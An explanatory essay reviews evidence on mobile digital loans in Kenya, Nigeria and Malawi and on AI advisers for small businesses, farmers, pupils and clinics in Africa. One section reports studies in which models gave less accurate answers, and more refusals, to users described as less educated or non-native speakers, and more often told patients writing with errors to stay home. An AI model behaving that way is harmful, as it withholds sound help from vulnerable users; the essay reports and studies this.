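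Nearly 90% of these households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a theft or the loss of a job. Of those that had, 68% below the cut-off cut some spending as a result, compared with about 62% above it. Households above the cut-off were also slightly more likely to spend money on education, but they did not have more savings or assets. The loans averaged only KSh 480, so they were unlikely to make people much richer.

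The six-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 12 points. Among all surveyed households, the share that cut spending after a shock was almost the same on both sides, at 63.3% above the cut-off and 62.8% below. The difference appears only when Bharadwaj and colleagues fit a line to the scores on each side and compare the two lines at the cut-off. This method is standard, and the result held for a narrower range of scores, but it depends partly on a statistical model. The bank also withheld these customers' full loan histories, partly because it feared the researchers could use them to build a better credit score. For most of these customers, the researchers knew the number of M-Shwari loans and the total borrowed, but not how each person's borrowing changed over time.

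*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2021), a similar study in Malawi, found even less. It surveyed 3,996 customers around the cut-off for Kutchova, a local bank's loan offered through the phone company Airtel's mobile-money service. The first loan was worth about $1.40. Just below the cut-off, 55% of people said they were satisfied with their financial well-being, and the share was 12 points higher just above it. The study found no clear effect on food security, savings or readiness for an emergency.

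### Random approvals at Tala

The most favourable results come from Kenya. In *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) used data from a lender they don't name. The Standard identifies it as Tala in *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*. From April 2018, the lender approved a small random share of the applicants its scoring model had rejected, to test how well the model worked. The researchers matched 5,023 of these borrowers with 4,352 rejected applicants who had similar scores and applied at about the same time.

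The borrowers took out an average of 4.5 loans over 158 days, paying about 15% for 27 days each time. By their last application, their reported monthly income had risen by 20.8% relative to the comparison group, and they were 23.5% more likely to have work. Data from their phones also showed more travel and larger transactions.

Tala approved applicants at random, but the researchers could measure a change in income only for people who applied again, because the income figures come from loan applications. Tala lets borrowers reapply only after they have repaid, which leaves out everyone who defaulted and never caught up. Rejected applicants dropped out of the comparison if Tala later approved them, as it might if their finances improved. The study therefore omits some of the borrowers who did worst and some of the rejected applicants who did best, and both omissions make the loans look better.

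Leaving out borrowers who default could make loans look much more helpful than they are. Suppose loans raise the monthly income of 75 borrowers by KSh 2,000 each, while another 25 borrowers default and each lose KSh 6,000 a month. The true average effect is zero, but a study of only the 75 who can reapply would report an average gain of KSh 2,000 a month.

Chen and colleagues tried to address this with data that Tala's app collects every month, whether or not people apply again. They followed 10,155 matched pairs for an average of 235 days and found that borrowers' transactions were 24.1% larger and their M-Pesa balances 4.4% higher than the comparison group's. This is better evidence because defaulters can stay in the data, though someone avoiding a lender may well delete its app. The larger transactions could also include loans from other lenders, because the researchers removed only Tala's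 own messages. The app data don't cover income, so the 20.8% figure still depends on people who came back for another loan.

### How modest gains and serious harm can both be real

Robinson and two colleagues reviewed eight studies of digital credit in 2022 and found that only three had solid evidence on borrowers' welfare: the Nigerian trial and the two cut-off studies. None of the three found statistically significant harm. Robinson had worked on the Malawian study and Blumenstock, another of the reviewers, on the Nigerian one, so both were partly assessing their own research. The review's findings need not contradict Kenya's record of blacklisted borrowers and collectors who shamed people in front of their families, because the two kinds of evidence describe different things.

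The studies estimate averages, which can hide losses. Researchers would find an average rise of about 0.28 standard deviations if everyone gained a little, but also if 80% of people gained 0.5 and the other 20% lost 0.6. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the studies were too small to detect such differences. Researchers can look for harm in a particular group, but they have to guess in advance which group to examine. The estimate would also be less precise, since the margin of error for a tenth of the sample is about three times as wide as for the whole sample.

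Some harms are also too rare to affect an average. If collectors humiliated one borrower in 200, a survey of 800 borrowers would include about four victims. A market with 3 million borrowers would have 15,000.

The lenders in these studies may also treat people better than most lenders do. The table shows their penalties at the time of the research. The lenders defined default differently, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

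| Lender | Charge for paying late | Consequence of default | Loans in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch (Nigeria) | None | No new loans | 7% |
| M-Shwari (Kenya) | 7.5% for another 30 days | A report to a credit bureau after 120 days | 7% |
| Kutchova (Malawi) | 12.5%, then another 10% | No new loans | 15% |
| Tala (Kenya) | 8%, charged once | No new loans until repayment; reports to credit bureaus until April 2020 | 5% |

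Chen and colleagues add that Tala doesn't contact borrowers' friends or relatives about debts. A lender that does contact them has little reason to invite researchers in, and Robinson and colleagues warn that scams and fraud are more likely among smaller lenders that nobody has studied.

People near a cut-off aren't typical customers either. In a separate sample that the bank gave Bharadwaj and colleagues, M-Shwari customers near the cut-off borrowed an average of KSh 3,217 in total over about a year, compared with KSh 8,266 for all customers. Someone whose limit has grown through years of repayment has more to lose than someone with a first loan of a few dollars. The Nigerian trial covered only new borrowers, and only for about three months.

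Finally, borrowers in trouble may not answer surveys, since someone hiding from debt collectors seems unlikely to reply to a text about a loan app. In Nigeria, people in the automatically approved group were slightly less likely to complete the survey. The researchers adjusted for this by giving more weight to groups with fewer answers, but that works only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Missing answers are less of a worry in Kenya and Malawi, where about 70% of people responded and the rate was similar on both sides of the cut-off. None of the surveys covered the relatives who receive collectors' calls or lend borrowers money to repay an app.

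Records of harm are also biased, because people complain about bad loans much more often than they report good ones. And someone who defaulted after a medical emergency might have been worse off without the loan.

### What taking out a loan shows

Demand for digital loans is high. In Nigeria, 85% of approved applicants took the loan. Critics suspect that many people borrow because they don't understand the cost, and in Malawi most borrowers didn't know the exact charge on their loan.

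Brailovskaya and colleagues ran a second study there to see whether better information would reduce demand. They randomly divided 26,467 customers into four groups. They offered the first group a 15-minute automated phone lesson about loan charges, late fees, the risks of default and the option of using savings instead. They offered the second a three-minute call that only mentioned Kutchova. The third received text messages about the terms, and the fourth received nothing. About half of the first group took the lesson.

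People offered the lesson were 17.9 percentage points more likely to know the loan charge and 15 points more likely to know that late fees existed. But they were also 4 points more likely to take out a loan over the next three months, compared with a base of 25.3% in the group that received nothing. Two-thirds of the people in the lesson group said the lesson had made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had thought. Each new loan was slightly more likely to be repaid, but people took out so many more loans that new customers offered the lesson were 1.7 points more likely to be in default after nine months, compared with a base of 14.9%.

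This is good evidence against the idea that ignorance alone drives demand, though it has a serious flaw. Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5%, and the researchers repeated that figure in the lesson. They later discovered from the loan records that customers were paying 12.5%, plus another 10% if they were still in debt 15 days later. The lesson therefore made the loans seem safer than they were. Brailovskaya and colleagues doubt that this explains the rise in borrowing, because most customers hadn't known about late fees at all. Still, the experiment shows that people wanted the loans on the advertised terms, but not whether they would have wanted them on the real ones.

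Borrowers' accounts suggest that some people borrow out of need and others for convenience. About 24% of Kutchova borrowers said they had the money available the last time they borrowed but found the loan easier to access. Another 48% said they had no money and didn't expect any soon. When the lender ran short of funds and turned customers away, about half of them went without all or part of what they had planned to buy.

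Nigerian applicants also showed little sign of underestimating how often they would borrow again, a mistake researchers have found among American payday borrowers. The Nigerians put their chance of borrowing in the next 30 days at 62% on average, but only 42% borrowed.

But marketing can also create demand. On one day in July 2019, Kutchova customers took out more than 2,000 loans, about twice as many as in a normal week, probably because of an advertising campaign. The lender lost an average of 10% on loans from the surge. Taking out a loan therefore shows that it looked better to the person than the alternatives they were considering at that moment. Those alternatives may have been poor, and the person might have chosen differently a day later.

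### What repayment shows

Repayment is weaker evidence than take-up because it depends heavily on how the lender designs the loan and collects the money. Kutchova's borrowers repaid 85% of loans in full, but only 38% on time. Late fees kept the product profitable, and the lender would have lost money if it had charged only the 2.5% it advertised. Among borrowers, those with higher credit scores paid more in late fees. The scoring firm had built its model to predict profit, and customers who repay late are profitable as long as they do repay.

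Some of these repayments were automatic. When a Kutchova loan fell due, Airtel added the 12.5% late fee and then took what it could from the customer's mobile-money account. This cleared many loans within hours of the deadline. Those customers had enough money to pay on time and would have avoided the fee by doing so, but a credit bureau would see that they had repaid in full.

Small changes in timing also affect repayment. *Are Borrowers Paid to Repay?* (Hu, Song and Yu) reports a field experiment on an Indonesian lending platform that randomly extended some loans by a day or two after approving them. When the extension moved the due date past the borrower's payday, the likelihood of repayment rose by 27%. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2025) found that in Mexico, doubling the time a lender took to deliver a loan, from ten hours to twenty, cut the likelihood of default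 by 21%. An extra day before the due date can determine whether the trader's record shows repayment or default, though it can hardly change whether the loan was worth taking.

Lenders usually report default per loan, which makes it sound rarer than it is for their customers. At one lender in Nigeria, 7% of loans ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. The lender bars defaulters from borrowing again, so these figures imply that people took out an average of just over three loans each in about three months.

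*Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, by Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, describes a recent trial that measured repayment and welfare separately. The trial was run with a digital lender and covered loans that were 90 to 150 days overdue. Its registration, *A Second Chance at Financial Inclusion* (Burlando, 2024), places it in Zambia and gives a planned sample of 4,500 people. One group received weekly reminders. The other groups received the same number of messages, which offered them a plan to repay in four weekly instalments, told them that repaying would make them eligible for new loans, or did both.

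The instalment plan increased the share of people who made a payment from 16% to 25%. This suggests that some defaulters wanted to pay but couldn't afford the whole amount at once, although three-quarters still paid nothing. The plan restored access to credit for those who repaid, but it did not otherwise improve borrowers' welfare. About 80% of the people who cleared their debts took another loan from the same lender.

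Messages about eligibility for new loans had little effect on repayment, and they may have worsened borrowers' stress and financial security. Burlando and colleagues report this possible harm cautiously, without estimating its size, and think the messages reminded people that they were shut out of credit. Plain reminders, compared with sending none, accounted for up to 69% of the instalment plan's total effect on how many people settled their debts. A lender that tracked only repayment would have good reason to send more messages, but could not tell whether they made people more anxious.

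Repayment shows that the lender got its money back and that the borrower had or could find enough cash at the time, but not where the cash came from or what the borrower gave up to pay.

### What satisfaction shows

Most borrowers say they are happy with their loans. In Nigeria, 94% of those surveyed did not regret borrowing, and about 85% called the terms fair. In Malawi, 90% liked Kutchova, though 12% had regretted a loan. These answers are hard to dismiss because borrowers know what they used the money for and what would have happened without it.

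But they depend on what people compare the loans with. Malawian moneylenders charged about 36% for two months, and village savings groups charged about 21%. Next to those, 10% for 15 days may seem reasonable, especially when the money arrives at once. If low expectations lead people to accept poor terms, their satisfaction will partly reflect how bad the alternatives are. Many of the Malawians who liked the product also didn't know what it cost. People who regret a loan may be the least willing to talk to a researcher, which is a particular problem in Nigeria, where so few of the people invited took part.

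Satisfaction is still more informative than repayment, because borrowers can take account of skipped meals and family arguments that no lender records. It is most useful when researchers ask about a person's life in general and compare the answers with those of people who couldn't borrow, as they did in Nigeria. A borrower who says a loan was fair is judging the lender, whereas the depression questionnaire covered how people had been sleeping, eating and feeling, and they didn't have to credit or blame the loan.

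### A trial that would settle the question

To find out whether repayment is a sign of benefit, researchers would need a trial that includes people with both high and low credit scores. A lender could record each applicant's predicted chance of repaying, then approve some at random and make the others wait. Repayment would be a reasonable guide to benefit only if the loans helped likely repayers much more than likely defaulters. In the Nigerian trial, likely defaulters may have gained more, but the differences between groups were mostly not statistically significant.

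The trial would have to last at least two years, so that credit limits could grow and debts could build up. Interviewers would need to find people in person, including those who had defaulted or deleted the app, and ask about missed meals, debts to relatives and calls from collectors. The researchers should hold the list of participants themselves, so that a lender couldn't withhold part of anyone's history. They couldn't ethically send people to a lender that shames its customers, but they could persuade such a lender to collect more gently from a random half of its overdue borrowers, and measure how much better those people fared.

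Such a trial would be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in a group at risk of harm, researchers would need to interview about 3,100 people from that group, half of them with access to loans. If the group made up a tenth of applicants and researchers chose interviewees at random, they would need 31,000 interviews, 19 times as many as in Nigeria. They would need far fewer if they could predict before the first loan who was at risk and interviewed mostly those people.

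## Does AI advice serve people it knows little about?

A chat assistant usually has less information about the Nairobi trader than a lender does, because it gets little beyond what she types. Optimists think this hardly matters. They argue that small businesses share many problems, so a capable model can give advice that is sound for most of them, and the trader can ignore whatever doesn't fit. Sceptics reply that working out which advice fits is the hard part, and that people whose businesses are struggling may be the worst at it.

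### An AI business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They recruited the owners through Facebook adverts that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting people who were already keen on it. The owners answered three surveys about their sales and profits from May to August 2023, and the researchers dropped anyone who skipped a survey, failed simple attention checks or turned out not to own a business.

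The typical participant was 26 and had been in business for about a year, in anything from clothing to poultry. Just over half had finished college, so they were better educated than most people in the informal economy. They may also have been familiar with AI, since 36% said in the baseline survey that they used ChatGPT at least weekly. However, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says 80% had never used a generative AI tool, which is hard to reconcile with the survey.

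The study randomly assigned 322 business owners to get access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp and 318 to receive links to business guides from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The researchers expected the guides to have almost no effect, since few people read such material, but receiving them gave the second group the same feeling of having been helped. This matters because owners reported their own profits, and people who have received a gift may report better results. About 97% of participants answered all four follow-up surveys over roughly the next two months.

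The adviser ran on GPT-4, with written instructions to mentor Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources. It was supposed to learn about the business, offer three to five cheap strategies, and expand on any the owner chose by number. It did not have the owners' survey answers or accounts. About 88% of the owners with access asked it something, but the median owner typed only about 60 words to it during the experiment.

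The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly sales and profits. Before seeing the results, the researchers planned to compare owners who started below the median on this index with those who started above it.

| Owners | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No detectable effect |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower sales and profits |
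| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

The evidence that the adviser harmed weak starters is stronger than the evidence that it helped strong ones, since the confidence interval for the benefit includes zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the adviser was harmless.

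### Similar advice, different choices

The 2024 draft attributed the gap to people who started out weaker asking for help with harder problems. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. Neither the questions nor the advice seemed to account for the gap, and the researchers now attribute it to which suggestions people acted on.

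According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, weak starters sent slightly more messages than strong ones (19 on average, compared with 16), and both groups' questions and the replies they received were about the same length. But when the researchers asked owners what they had changed in their businesses, 41% of weak starters without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. Access made no clear difference to the share among strong starters. Strong starters who had the adviser described their changes in less common words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", a sign that the changes were more specific to their businesses. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

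This is a plausible explanation of the harm, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The experiment randomly assigned the adviser, but owners chose whether to cut prices, and those who did may have differed in other ways that hurt their sales.

Two complete chats in the appendix show how reasonable advice can fail to suit the person receiving it. In one, a milk seller who had started below the median wrote that a supplier had raised prices, that the shop had then raised its own, and that some customers had left. The adviser recommended explaining the increase to customers, which costs nothing. It also suggested small gifts of tea or sugar, a free litre with every ten, and "buy one get one free". These are common tactics, but the adviser never asked how much the seller earned per litre.

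Suppose the seller pays KSh 60 a litre and charges KSh 70. Ten litres earn a profit of KSh 100. Adding a free eleventh litre cuts that to KSh 40, so the seller would need to sell two and a half times as much milk on this offer to make the same profit. "Buy one get one free" would lose KSh 50 on each pair of litres.

The same seller asked what else to stock, and the adviser's list included yoghurt and cheese. The adviser recommended starting with a small quantity and warned that dairy needs proper storage. The seller later reported trouble finding a supplier and a poor response from customers, and then said that yoghurt hadn't worked. The adviser responded by suggesting cheese-making, ice cream and training workshops. It didn't ask why the yoghurt had failed or whether the shop had a fridge.

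The other chat was with an above-median owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus. The adviser's first suggestions were just as general: unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and sponsoring local events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more than low-income customers could pay, and later that feedback from passing travellers might not be very useful. The adviser then proposed cheaper ingredients, paper punch cards and asking regulars for feedback instead. The owner's objections had supplied the missing context, while the milk seller had mostly picked numbers from the list.

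### Evidence that personal advice adds little

The Kenyan experiment did not vary how much the adviser knew, so it can't show that a better-informed adviser would have spared the weak starters. A trial of farming advice suggests that it might not have. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) reports on a trial with about 2,000 farmers in India and 1,256 in Kenya over three growing seasons. In a random half of 257 villages, farmers could send photographs of their crops to agronomists, who replied with advice based on them. Farmers in the other villages received general messages. No AI was involved, so the trial tested personal advice itself rather than any particular model.

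Personal advice did not improve knowledge, yields or incomes, and farmers didn't find it more relevant than the general messages. In both groups, farmers who received and read many messages did better than similar farmers who didn't, and Ceballos and colleagues conclude that investment should go into getting people to engage with advice. But that comparison wasn't randomised, so the farmers who read many messages may simply be more diligent.

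The result suggests that more personal data doesn't always make advice better. But the agronomists could learn only about the crop from the photographs, not about the farmer's money, labour or nearest shop. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and gets a correct diagnosis of fall armyworm from an AI app, which then recommends a spray she can't afford. A sharper photograph would not help her. Similarly, the missing fact in the milk seller's case was the profit on a litre.

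### What newer models have done

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is several generations old. A current model might advise a seller with a thin margin to avoid discounts without being prompted to, but someone would still have to give it the margin.

The clearest results with newer models come from schools. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes, held between October and December 2025. Half the classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later Gemini 3.0 Pro, in some of their maths lessons. Teachers chose the topics and led the discussions, and pupils worked in pairs. Test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

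Stronger pupils gained more here too. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of initial maths skill. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that better models won't fix this on their own, and suspect that motivation and weak reading are part of the cause.

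A Nigerian trial comes closest to showing the largest gains among the people who were furthest behind. According to the World Bank, whose researchers ran the trial, secondary pupils in Edo State attended an after-school English programme twice a week for six weeks. A teacher introduced each topic and guided them in using a chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists 759 pupils in the study. ZME Science reports that English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations and that girls, who had started behind boys, gained more. However, pupils with better marks beforehand also gained more than others. The programme therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between girls and boys without helping the weakest pupils most.

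Lessons suit an assistant that knows little about its user, because fractions work the same way for every pupil. The teacher has also already decided what the class should learn, whereas nobody had made that kind of decision for the milk seller.

For adults, most newer projects report use and satisfaction instead of outcomes. The ILO has built a WhatsApp adviser called SABY on the same training series as the guides in the Kenyan experiment. By July 2026, 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it, but as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *Africa’s Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count*, such figures don't show whether anyone earned more. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports high satisfaction among 800 users of AI advisers for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following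 AI recommendations* found that most of 450 Kenyan users trusted FarmerChat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green.

How much people use or trust an AI adviser is a poor measure of whether it helps them. In the Kenyan experiment, the participants who started out weak used the adviser at least as much as anyone else, and they might have lost less if they had trusted it less.

Several trials now under way will measure outcomes:

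- Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, describes a test of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that runs until March 2027 and covers farming practices, yields and income.
- Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala.
- Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026), in *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, plan to compare a spoken AI assistant with structured lessons in Tanzania. It may be the most relevant to the trader, because it covers self-employed people and asks after six months whether they borrow more productively.

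Six months may still be too short to show whether effects last. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* that when an economist sent business lessons to Kenyan entrepreneurs by text message, their knowledge and management improved at first, but the effects had vanished a year after the launch. The harm from an AI adviser could fade in the same way, or it could last if a business runs out of cash.

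### Worse answers for some users

So far, AI advice has been much the same for everyone, but a model may give worse answers to people who seem less educated or who write in a less common language.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions along with a short invented biography of the person asking. The models tended to be less accurate when the biography described someone with little schooling or weak English, and the drop was largest when it described both. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated person who wasn't a native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

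Users rarely describe themselves to an AI system, but their writing gives clues about who they are. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, stray spaces or hesitant wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Four models, including GPT-4, became 7% to 9% more likely to tell the patient to manage at home. A patient who writes with difficulty could miss treatment as a result.

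These models are all old, and the gaps may have changed. Language is the one area where successive models are easy to compare, and the gaps between languages have shrunk quickly. In OpenAI's own tests, accuracy on simple science questions in Hausa, a major West African language, rose from 26% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% with GPT-4o in 2024. On a harder exam in August 2025, GPT-5 scored about 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, compared with 90% or 91% in French and Spanish. The gap for Swahili had nearly closed, but GPT-5 still gave more than twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba as in Spanish.

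Exam scores probably understate the difficulty for the trader. Professional translators wrote the exam questions in standard Swahili, but she may type in Sheng, the Nairobi mixture of Swahili, English and other languages, or prefer to talk. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, say that developers of an Indian voice assistant for farmers had to get speech recognition and local farming terms right before the advice was useful. A system that mishears the name of a pest will give a fluent answer to the wrong question. Early feedback on FarmerChat in Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* suggests that voice matters most to farmers with little schooling, so speech recognition errors would affect them most. Even a model that understands every word may give weaker advice if its reward model was trained on data from few people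 like the user.

### Asking before advising

The most direct remedy is for the assistant to learn about the person first. The Kenyan experiment shows that instructing it to do so may not be enough. GPT-4 had instructions to learn about the business before offering strategies, but in the two published chats it usually gave five suggestions at once. It asked the fast-food owner for details only once, in a message that also contained five suggestions. Two of its questions were about the stall's location and competitors, which the owner had already described.

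Relying on users to describe their situation didn't work either. The researchers coached everyone to do so with a model question from a sugarcane farmer that gave the size of the plot, the location and the effects of a drought, but the average question was still only about 14 words long.

In a British experiment, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024), they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Users often left out important symptoms and sometimes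 ignored a correct suggestion.

There is good evidence that assistants miss what users don't volunteer, but much less evidence that asking questions fixes this. No trial has yet measured how people's incomes differ when an AI adviser asks questions first instead of answering at once. Each question also gives a busy trader another chance to give up, and the farming trial suggests that advice is less useful when it loses people's attention. In Sierra Leone, pupils kept using Gemini even though it asked questions in 76% of its messages, but they were in a classroom and the questions were meant to teach them.

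Choosing questions carefully would keep the burden of asking them low. Asking the milk seller "What do you pay for a litre, and what do you sell it for?" would have ruled out the worst offers.

### Stating assumptions about money and options

An assistant can also answer at once and say what its answer depends on. If the trader asks how to earn more, it might suggest buying a whole bale of clothes instead of single pieces, "if you can spare KSh 8,000 until they sell and have somewhere dry to keep them". She can see immediately whether she meets those conditions, and say so in a few words if she doesn't.

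The Kenyan adviser had assumptions of this kind but did not state them to its users. Its instructions described users as people with limited resources and told it to avoid costly ideas. This helped with some questions. The researchers say that GPT-4 might otherwise have recommended venture capital to people who would do better to start a savings group. But the instruction did not rule out discounts, which need no money up front but reduce the profit on each sale. If the adviser had written "this works only if you earn more than KSh 6 on each litre", the seller could have checked whether that was true.

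FarmerChat's developers have reviewers check answers before farmers see them, to make sure they take account of what farmers can afford, the labour they have and what local shops stock. This review should catch advice to buy a spray that almost no farmer can afford, but not advice to buy one that is too expensive only for a particular farmer in a particular month.

A trial in northern Nigeria will give the first direct evidence on part of this question. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes a study in 240 maize-growing villages in which farmers get AI advice on fertiliser, with or without a statement of the risk that the fertiliser won't pay for itself. The researchers will measure what farmers invest and earn. Stating the conditions that advice depends on may well help people who check them and do little for those who don't, in which case the people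 who were already doing well would again be the ones to benefit.

### Handing over to a person

In the third design, the AI passes difficult or risky questions to someone who can visit the business or already knows it. Otis and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes decisions, along with warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins.

People seem to want a person to check AI advice. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), Ghanaian farmers said they trusted an AI diagnosis more when they knew that a government farming adviser had checked it. The paper treats this as proof that purely automated advice lacks credibility, which is too much to conclude from the opinions of 36 people who were using the checked version. Greater trust also benefits farmers only if the check catches errors.

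Stronger evidence comes from clinics in Nairobi, where AI advised the clinician rather than the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. A tool built on GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study. The clinician could examine the patient, ask which medicines they could afford, and overrule the tool, so the tool did not need complete information about the patient.

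Teachers were also present in the school trials. None of this work separates the person's contribution from the AI's, because no group used the same AI alone. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* claims that combining AI with human advisers increases its impact and lowers costs. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a trial in 317 villages, running until 2028, that introduces FarmerChat through such advisers.

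There are too few human advisers to take many referrals. Kenya has about one public farming adviser for every 5,000 farmers, according to Pethe. If an app referred only 2% of those farmers each week, the adviser would get 100 cases, or 20 every working day. The Kenyan AI business adviser cost a few dollars per participant, compared with hundreds for most training programmes, and handing cases to humans would quickly use up that saving. An assistant would have to limit referrals to decisions that could do lasting damage, such as borrowing to buy stock. Even then, the trader is less likely than a farmer to have a public adviser, and she may not want to tell the people who know her business best, her sister and the members of her savings group, about her debts.
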